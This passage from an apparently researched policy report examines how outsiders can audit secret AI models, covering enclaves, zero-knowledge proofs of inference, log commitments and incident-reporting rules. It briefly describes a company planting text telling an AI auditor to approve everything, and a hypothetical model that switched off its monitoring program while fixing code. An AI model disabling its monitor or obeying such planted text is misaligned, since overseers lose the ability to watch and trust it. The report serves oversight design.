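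A model's hash changes completely if the company alters a single weight. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a different hash. Schnabl and colleagues therefore have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. They suggest that a company could then audit the compressed version and deploy the original.

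That seems too generous, because two versions of a model can behave differently. In their trial, the compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test and the full one 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The versions gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%. But an audit of the weaker version could miss dangerous abilities that the full version has.

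The signed record also has to cover more than the weights. Bicakci's design adds the model's instructions, the scoring rules and the applicant's document. An enclave in Example A would similarly need to record the model's instructions, any filter for schools and hospitals, and the intelligence reports the model received.

Deployment may eventually not require an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs would rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chip, but they are still far too slow for routine use with large models. Brundage and colleagues mention techniques that could detect significant changes to a model's weights from its answers alone. These techniques would suit a model that customers can query, but researchers do not yet know how reliable they are.

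### Trials so far

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined piloted an enclave test with Anthropic and staff from Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The partners ran the test on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

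Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest reviewing and approving. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organizations' real secrets.

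Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge measured the cost of a more complete design. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1, with eight billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. These enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

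The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as GPUs. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost is for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202 on the GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU, and newer enclaves can use one. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran on a platform from Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting. The testers ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave made ordinary use of the model 6.7% slower. When the testers added a tool that copies out the model's intermediate calculations, the run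 was 33.4% slower inside the enclave than the same run outside it.

The difference comes from how the processor and the GPUs communicate. Normally the processor sends a GPU one instruction to replay a recorded sequence of operations. The tool cannot inspect the operations in a replay, so when it is in use the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and the enclave encrypts all that traffic. On a second model, turning off the recordings alone caused most of the slowdown.

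Tinfoil is describing its own product, but it reports the higher figure and gives a plausible explanation for it. If the figures are right, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an auditor access to a model's internals, at least for a model that fits on one machine. The trial could not show whether a company would trust the system with a secret model, because GLM-5.1's weights are public.

### Google's double-blind pilot

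Google has trusted an enclave with a secret model. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, Brundage's institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered topics including chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

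The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so they learned much more than an overall score. Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Trask and colleagues explain how the tests worked but do not report how the model performed, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

The report lists several shortcuts. Google could not replace all its secret code with public functions in time, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy. Google's own service both signed and verified the attestation.

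These shortcuts matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer have no reason to collude against the user. That is reassuring when the cloud provider has no interest in the test, but AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, which also ran the building, the machine and the verification service. The pilot probably protected well against Google accidentally training on the prompts, a common problem with benchmarks, but much less well against a deliberate attempt to read them.

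In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that enclave tests needed to become significantly more efficient before they would suit the most advanced models. The Tinfoil and Google trials suggest quick progress, but the largest models must be spread across many machines. This creates new risks, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal the model's design. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

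Hospitals have the same problem because they cannot freely share patient records with companies that sell medical AI. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a new service that tests medical models on such records inside enclaves. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. If CAISI adopted the method, a company could submit a model without giving the government a usable copy of it.

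### An AI auditor that answers yes or no

Someone has to read the company's records to establish whether managers in Example B approved staff use before the safety tests were finished, because a fixed set of test questions cannot show this. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes having an AI model inside an enclave read the records. The outsider asks questions, and the AI auditor searches the private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

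Before the audit, the company computes a hash of every file, so it cannot swap one while the auditor is working. It also limits the number of questions. Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits of information, and 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a file or even a typical 256-bit encryption key, but enough to reveal a valuable secret, such as whether the company has abandoned a line of research. Rowstron suggests the company could approve each question first, though it might then reject the awkward ones.

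Rowstron, who works at ARIA, a British research funding agency, tried the method on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The AI auditor treated the code as private and took about 20 to 85 minutes per project to answer five broad questions. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. Rowstron then repeated the audits with the wrong paper for each project, and the auditor correctly answered no to both questions every time.

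The other three questions were whether the code seemed complete and tested, was of production or prototype quality, and implemented cryptography correctly. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. For one project, the system judged the code complete even though it found that the code did not implement the paper. A second AI tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons. This kind of AI auditor seems useful for factual questions, such as whether a certain approval exists, but not yet for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate.

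The trial used a simulated enclave because Rowstron's computer lacked the hardware for a real one, and the auditor sent material from the files to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet. A company that wanted to keep its files from competitors would need a capable model running entirely inside the enclave. The Tinfoil figures suggest that this is now practical.

The company could also plant a sentence in its files telling the AI auditor to approve everything. Rowstron relies on deterrence and does not claim to prevent this. The auditor keeps a signed record of every file it reads, which would include the planted text. But only the company can decrypt the detailed record, so an outsider who suspected cheating would need the company's cooperation or a court order to read it. The hashes also do not show that the company supplied every relevant file.

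### Apple and WhatsApp

Apple has used attestation on a much larger scale since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises to use each request only to produce the answer and never to store it. A device checks a server's attestation before sending it a request, and Apple publishes the compiled software so that researchers can examine it.

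Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it followed the published design. The system's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's promise not to retain them, although a server could store requests without letting them affect later answers.

The researchers also found differences between the documents and the running system. Apple's published source code checks the signature on a pass that each device presents, but the servers accepted passes with the signature blanked out. "One-time" tokens worked between two and five times. Neither fault let the researchers bypass the whole login process. But because outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's software from source, someone who had read only the source code would have misunderstood what the servers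 did.

A more serious flaw became public in May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information from the servers, and that newer versions of the software are not affected. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000. The flaw was in Apple's own approved software, so checking hashes would presumably not have revealed it, and finding it took a person with a reason to look.

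Apple also uses conventional auditors. Its *SOC 3* (2026) includes a report by Ernst & Young, covering the year to April 2026, on Apple's controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute. The audit complements attestation, because a signature is only as trustworthy as the people and procedures that prepared the machine.

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it does not control the building. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra precautions that Apple planned to phase in over the summer. Apple keeps a permanent public-style ledger of these machines, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestations based on chips from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines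 so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple states that it does not rely solely on enclaves to stop attackers with privileged access, and an auditor with fewer resources probably should not either.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta introduced in 2025, uses enclaves to summarize messages without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. Meta commissioned NCC Group to review the system's security. Reviews like this can find mistakes in the software that a hash identifies, but they have to be repeated as the software changes.

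### Attacks on the hardware

Academic researchers have broken several assumptions behind enclaves. One is that the software controlling the host machine cannot learn an enclave's secrets or interfere with its work. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks of both kinds on AMD's enclaves, from 2021 and 2024. A cloud operator already controls that software, so it would not need physical access to the machine to attempt such attacks.

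Encrypted memory may not protect an enclave from someone with physical access to the machine. In December 2024, European researchers showed that a person with brief physical access could defeat this protection on AMD processors, and AMD issued firmware updates. In October 2025, researchers in the United States used physical access and inexpensive equipment to extract secret signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines, in an attack called TEE.fail. Both companies replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

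A leaked signing key is worse for an audit than leaked test questions. Anyone who has the key can falsely certify that the agreed software ran, and the signed statement would look genuine to everyone who checked it. A cloud provider with physical access and enough skill might be able to cheat this way alone, which weakens the argument that it would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most customers, because a large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and its employees would gain little by attacking one customer's machine. It is weaker for an audit, where the machine may belong to the organization being audited, which could gain from attacking it.

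Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them to make the results agree. But every enclave receives the weights and the questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both. The nonprofit in Example B could limit this risk by repeating only part of the test on a second type of chip, using questions it was willing to have leaked.

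### Who owns the machine in Examples A and B

The company in Example B would probably prefer to use its own data center, because the weights would never leave the building. That is the worst choice for the nonprofit, since the company has reason to want the questions and a good result, and it would have unlimited physical access to the machine. If the nonprofit owned the machine, the company would have to worry that the nonprofit's staff might take the weights, or that a burglar might, since a small office is easier to break into than a data center.

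A commercial cloud is the obvious compromise, but the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or have invested in companies that do. The two sides should look for a provider with no stake in the result and let the nonprofit inspect the machine before the test. They may also need suitable chips. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs discuss both AI chips with built-in enclave features and AI chips connected to an enclave on an ordinary processor.

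An enclave would also make it harder for officials to copy the weights during the government's test of Example B in a secure room. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the room could still attack the hardware, so the guards and access logs would still be needed.

In Example A, the command owns the machine, so the supplier might want an enclave to make the weights harder for the command or its contractors to copy. There is already some military interest. According to NVIDIA marketing material, the US Navy successfully tested Llama 3 models on H100s with the enclave features switched on.

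Verifying an attestation normally requires certificates, and sometimes a service, from the internet, which the command's air-gapped network cannot reach. Staff could carry in the chip manufacturer's certificates on approved media and update them regularly, so that an inspector general's team could check the signatures on site. If the certificates were out of date, the team might accept a chip that the manufacturer no longer approved.

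The enclave would probably be most useful after a mistake. If it signed every ranked list together with the hashes of the model, its instructions and the reports it had received, an investigator could tell which version put a school near the top. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use for self-driving cars after an accident. The command could still delete the records, so someone outside it would need to keep a copy of the signatures, or at least a count of them.

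The command would also have the same physical access to its machine as the company in Example B has in its own data center. It has little reason to steal the weights, but after a disastrous strike somebody might want to make it look as if the model had given different advice. Guards who answer to the commander would do little to prevent that. Tamper-evident seals and unannounced visits by the inspector general would help more.

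An enclave could also count how often protected sites appeared in the model's top ten and release only that number, so the auditors would never see the intercepted calls. But the number might itself be classified, so an official would still have to approve its release, and the enclave's signature would not affect that decision.

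## Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An operator can protect its records against undetected changes without special hardware. In Example A, the command could give an outsider a fingerprint of each day's logs, and an auditor who arrived six months later could check that nobody had edited them since. Such a fingerprint is called a commitment because it fixes the data without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify a claim about committed data without seeing it. Commitments require almost no computation. Proofs about large language models were impractical until recently, but by November 2026 a single graphics chip could produce one for a short request in seconds.

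### Committing to a day's logs

Suppose the model in Example A handles 1,000 requests in a day. For each one, the command's software stores the reports the model received, its ranked list, the analyst's decision and the time. It adds a long random number to the record and hashes both. Without the random number, someone could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by hashing it.

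The software then builds a hash tree. It joins the 1,000 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. At midnight the command sends the root to the inspector general. The root is usually 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the records, but an official would still have to approve its release from the classified network.

To open a record later, the command gives the auditor the record, its random number and the ten hashes needed to recalculate the root. If anyone has changed a single character, the recalculated root will not match the original. For a day with a million records, the auditor would need only 20 hashes for each record opened.

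The auditor has to choose the records at random after receiving the root. If the command knew the choice in advance, it could clean up only those records.

### How many records to open

Suppose a share *p* of the records are bad, for instance because an analyst approved a list in under ten seconds. A record drawn at random is fine with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor draws *k* records independently, all of them are fine with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one bad record is therefore:

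1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the records are bad, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one bad record. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance with 300 samples falls to 26%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* samples, where *p* is the fraction of records that are bad.

A sample of 300 records works about as well for a log of ten million as for a log of ten thousand, which suits an inspector general with a small team. If all 300 are fine, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the whole log is bad.

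The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad record they open. An auditor who misses half of them has a 78% chance of catching one with 300 samples, not 95%. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare disaster. If one list in 10,000 led to a strike on a school, 300 samples would include it only 3% of the time. The auditor should therefore also open records chosen for a specific reason, such as every list that preceded a report of civilian deaths.

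### Events that nobody logged

The root covers only the records put into the tree. If an analyst queries the model from a second terminal with logging switched off, the auditor could open every record and find no trace of the query. The command could also delete an awkward record before midnight, and the root would match the shortened log.

Deletions are the easier problem. The software can number the requests and include the previous record's hash in each new record, so that removing a record breaks the chain. It can also send a root every few minutes instead of every day. If several outsiders receive each root and compare their copies, the command cannot show different versions of the log to different auditors.

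To find events that were never logged, the auditor needs records kept by someone else. In Example A, the auditor could start from the strike orders and drone flight logs and ask for the ranked list behind each strike. In Example B, the data center's figures for chip use might show far more work than the logged requests would require. Neither comparison is conclusive, because officers also choose targets without the model and the company's chips run many other jobs.

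It may work better to make unlogged events useless. Web browsers do this with certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. After attackers obtained false certificates in 2011, Google engineers designed public hash-tree logs for them, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging. The command's strike-planning software could similarly reject any target list without a receipt from the log. An analyst could still copy a target by hand and claim to have found it without the model, but this would require deliberate deceit, not just forgetting a setting.

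### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The auditor in Example A needs a clearance because someone has to read the records the auditor opens. With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor can answer some questions without anyone reading the secret part.

Suppose evaluators in Example B want to check that an answer came from the model they tested last month. The company has already published a commitment to that model's weights. It sends the answer with a proof that it knows weights matching the commitment and that those weights produce this answer from this question. The evaluators' software checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, without ever receiving the weights.

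To produce the proof, the company's software rewrites the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. It uses lookup tables for steps that do not fit this form, such as exponentials. It then runs the model and commits to a very long list of intermediate values.

Checking every value would amount to running the model again, so the software encodes the list of values as a polynomial, a formula whose graph is a curve. Two different polynomial curves can meet at only a limited number of points (two straight lines, for example, cross at most once). If the required equations hold at a point drawn at random from a very large range, they almost certainly hold for the whole list. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for openly available models, draws many of these points from a set of about 2^124 numbers. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the software also mixes in random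 values that hide the real ones.

Solberg describes three obstacles with large models. The first is rounding. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the chip's software or the number of requests the chip handles at once, so there is no single correct result to prove. The company therefore has to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

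These proofs also use clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a large prime. A cheat could exploit this to pass off one number as another, just as 13 hours looks the same as one hour on a clock, so the proof must show that no number went past the limit. The last obstacle is scale, since running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights produces about 600 billion values that the software must commit to. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, is especially slow to prove. *NanoZK* (2026) calls it the bottleneck, and in the tests reported in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), one part of it took more than half of the proving time.

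### A bank's credit model

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for using such proofs in ordinary audits. In its hypothetical example, a bank has to show an auditing firm that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank trained the model on sensitive data and wants to keep the model secret.

The bank commits to a bundle containing the weights, the lookup tables and the calculation in the form the proof requires. It also uses a hash tree to commit to a set of test inputs the regulator has approved. The proof shows that an input belongs to that set and that the approved bundle produced the stated score from it. If the firm's check succeeds, the software returns "compliant".

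Proving one score from a credit model with 7,800 weights took 0.74 seconds, about 100,000 times as long as calculating the score. Checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. An image classifier with 3.5 million weights took 7.8 seconds to prove. These times are acceptable for an occasional audit, the use Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend. For a constant stream of scores, they suggest proving a random fraction and linking the rest in a hash chain.

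The word "compliant" overstates what the proof shows, because the bank could still score its customers with a different model. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. They suggest addressing this with an enclave or a hash chain of every input and output the bank serves. They also tell auditors to combine the proof with other evidence before issuing a certificate.

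The proof type they chose also relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. They accept this because a bank's audit matters for five to ten years. A military record can stay classified for 25 years or more, so Example A would need a hash-based proof, which should resist quantum computers better.

### From hours to seconds

Two papers from 2024 describe most of what auditors want from these proofs, though both used models far smaller than today's chatbots. ZKAudit, by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can check how a company trained a model and whether the training data included copyrighted work, without revealing the data or the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, by Tobin South and colleagues, uses proofs to certify that a private model reached a stated score on a public test.

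Language models were the difficult part. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered proofs prohibitively slow for models with tens of billions of weights. That was out of date by November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a system called FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists how long earlier systems took, including the one in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the speed of Anthropic's system.

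| System | Model | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 61 minutes on 128 virtual processors | Song |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 13 minutes on one GPU | Song |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | 22 seconds on a CPU | Solberg |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU | Pogorelec |
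| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 93 seconds per 4,096 tokens on one GPU | Solberg |

The hardware and the exact claims differ, so the table shows a trend rather than a ranking. The trend is steep even for a single model. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Proofs for this model are easier because it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token.

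With FlashProve, a company takes about 39 minutes to commit to its model, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Proving every answer this way would take too much computation, but an auditor needs only a sample. In Example B, the company could commit to all its staff's requests and answers in a hash tree, and the evaluators could then demand proofs for 300 of them. If 1% of the answers had come from a different model, the evaluators would have a 95% chance of noticing. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could produce those proofs in about 46 minutes. That estimate is for requests of 1,024 tokens, but engineers who use a model to write code often send far longer ones.

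### What the new proofs leave out

Solberg, who built a competing system, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice to come next. An optional setting checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices that make a model's answers vary, and an answer that someone has cut short passes as complete.

The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model, whose top choice differed from the ordinary version's at 7% to 9% of positions in Anthropic's tests and about 14% in the main model Solberg tested. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the company would have to use that version in practice. Otherwise the proof would apply only to a model similar to the one in use.

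Sable proves the full answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. It could work for a command that runs an open model, but not for the company in Example B.

Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team used a computer to verify the mathematical guarantees behind FlashProve, but the team does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. According to Pogorelec, the program that produces the proofs has no formal verification. This should worry the company more than the auditor, because a sound checker would still reject false claims from a faulty program, but that program might leak the weights.

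*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves time by proving less. The prover puts a model's intermediate calculations into a hash tree and opens a few random paths through it. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, the prover has to reveal the weights along each opened path, so an auditor who made many checks would gradually collect pieces of the model.

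Song's design also relies on samples, but it hides the weights and works with the ordinary model instead of a whole-number copy. The number of samples depends on how much cheating the auditor will tolerate. At the default setting, a company could skip almost half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Song defends this by arguing that realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affects nearly all of the computation. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by about 6.6.

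Song's software needs the 315 samples because it derives them from a hash of the company's own commitment, which lets anyone check the proof later. A company could keep making slightly different commitments until it got samples that missed the bad parts. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and still keeps the chance of success below about one in a trillion. An auditor who draws the samples in person doesn't need this margin and could use far fewer. With 20 samples, a company that cheats on half its computation would escape detection only about once in a million times.

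Proofs about training are less advanced. An evaluator in Example B might want to confirm that the company had not trained the model on the test questions. *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights. But each proof covers a single challenge of 512 tokens, while companies train large models on trillions of tokens.

### Inspecting nuclear warheads

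Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. A country that agrees to dismantle a warhead has to convince them that the object in the container is a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal its design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed box containing a detector and a computer. The computer compares the measurements with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and a green or red light shows the result without anyone seeing the measurements.

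Both sides then have to trust the box. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green, and the host worries that the box stores what it measures. To reduce both risks, they can design the box together, build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together and rehearsed an inspection in Norway with a mock warhead. Neither project led to routine inspections.

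In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret measurements in the first place:

1. The inspectors pick a reference warhead they have reason to trust, perhaps one from a deployed missile.
2. The host secretly preloads two identical sets of detectors with counts that mirror the reference warhead. A detector that few neutrons will reach starts with a high count, and one that many will reach starts with a low count.
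3. The inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead under inspection.
4. The host sends neutrons through both objects, which add to the counts. If the warheads match, every detector ends near the same agreed number, which reveals nothing about the design. If they differ, a pattern appears.

A host with a fake warhead could preload one set to suit the fake, but the coin toss would send that set to the wrong object half the time. After ten rounds, the host would escape detection less than once in a thousand attempts.

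A team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the principle in 2016 with neutrons and arrangements of metal cubes, but no arms control treaty has adopted it. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. A working method evidently did not persuade governments to let inspectors near their warheads, and AI companies may be just as slow to accept proofs they could already produce.

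The protocol also depends on the reference warhead. It shows that two objects match, so if the reference is fake, a second fake will pass. A commitment to a model has the same weakness, because somebody still has to establish that the company committed to the model that matters. This is harder for AI than for weapons because models can be copied. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help regulators check whether a company's chips serve only approved models. But a proof, like an enclave's signature, gives no information about a secret model running on other chips.

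### When the proof is valid and the answer is wrong

Suppose the command in Example A proves that the approved model ranked a certain building first using exactly the reports in the log. The building is a school, but one of the reports, two years out of date, describes it as a barracks. The proof is still valid, because the calculation was correct even though the input was false. If a camera signed its footage, an auditor could confirm when it was recorded, but not whether the person who identified the building as a barracks was right.

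A proof also cannot make up for a badly chosen test. The bank could prove that its credit model is 90% accurate on the approved test inputs, but this would not show whether the model turns down qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods, which is what the regulator should have asked.

The proof does not establish whether the strike was lawful either. A signed log could show that the officer approved the list at 2:14 a.m. after looking at it for nine seconds, but investigators would still have to question the officer and judge whether nine seconds was enough. The proof would at least settle which version of the model had run, so they could start with the old report and find out why nobody had corrected it.

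## Reporting incidents that cannot be made public

A signed log helps investigators only if somebody tells them something went wrong. When the system is secret, the people who know about a mistake are usually inside the organization that made it. California and the European Union require AI companies to report serious incidents in confidence, and members of Congress have proposed similar duties for the Pentagon and its suppliers. The existing rules are too new to have much of a record, but aviation, medicine and the car industry have tried confidential reporting for years, with mixed results.

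### From discovery to lesson

Suppose an analyst in Example A sees that an entry on the model's list is a school, which an outdated report called a barracks. The analyst deletes it and moves on to the next entry. Nobody is hurt, and no one else learns that the school was on the list.

If the analyst reports the incident, somebody has to check quickly whether that old report is influencing other lists and whether other commands use the same database. A short warning to check the dates of sources could go out that afternoon. Explaining why the model ignored the date might take months and require the supplier's help.

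Each reader needs a different version of the incident report. Analysts elsewhere need the warning, and the supplier's engineers need a reconstructed example without the real intelligence. Congress needs to know how often such incidents happen. The public could learn that the military found and fixed a problem with outdated sources, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

In Example B, an engineer discovers that the unreleased model switched off a monitoring program while fixing some code. The security team must decide whether this was a clumsy repair or an attempt to avoid being watched. If the team decides it was a clumsy repair, it may not report the incident to anyone else, even if engineers at another company saw the same thing the week before.

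### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 includes a duty to report incidents. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. For these general-purpose models, the act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 adds deadlines.

Two American proposals concern military AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would cover companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the annual defense policy law, would instead create a reporting program inside the Defense Department.

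| Rule | Examples of what triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Loss of control that injures someone; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's emergency services office; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, violation of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | National regulator |
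| AI Act code, general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious security breaches such as stolen weights | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a security breach | The Commission's AI Office |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill (proposed) | Stolen weights; material vulnerabilities; worrying model behavior | 72 hours for security incidents, 7 days for the rest | Defense Department |
| Section 1501 (proposed) | Harm, breached guardrails, degraded performance, near misses | "Prompt" | A designated defense official |

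The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the model in Example B, and the company might have no duty under this part of the law to tell California. The Banks-Gillibrand bill, by contrast, would require a covered company to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours.

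The model that switched off its monitor might not trigger a California report either. For a report to be required, the company would have to conclude that the model had used deception to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also send reports to the emergency office, but only if they know about the incident.

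Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. For vulnerabilities and worrying behavior, the seven-day deadline in the Banks-Gillibrand bill would start only when the contractor discovers that the issue is material. A contractor could investigate for three months, decide that the issue was material, and still report on time.

The bill partly makes up for this by requiring companies to certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete. That information would include who can access the weights, past evasions of safeguards and actions that a model took unprompted. An executive who signed while engineers were investigating a serious problem would be taking a legal risk, so the requirement might lead companies to disclose some slow investigations.

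California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary with the incidents anonymized and combined. With only a handful of developers covered, the office may struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which company was involved. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, also raises the earlier problem of how the state should triage the reports it receives. A small office might receive reports of a stolen password and a model that resists shutdown on the same morning, and would need someone who understood which was more urgent.

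These rules would reveal little about Example A. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the AI Act excludes military systems. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require the supplier to report weaknesses it discovered, but a supplier that hands over its model cannot see the lists the command receives. Only Section 1501 would clearly cover the analyst who found the school.

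### The unfinished defense bill

Section 1501 is a promising design. It would accept reports from service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors, and its definition of an incident includes events that "could have resulted in" significant harm. The official in charge would have access to logs and model information, look for patterns and send alerts. If a problem were serious enough to need a department-wide response, someone would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before units continued using the system. Congress would get an unclassified report every year through 2031, possibly with a classified annex.

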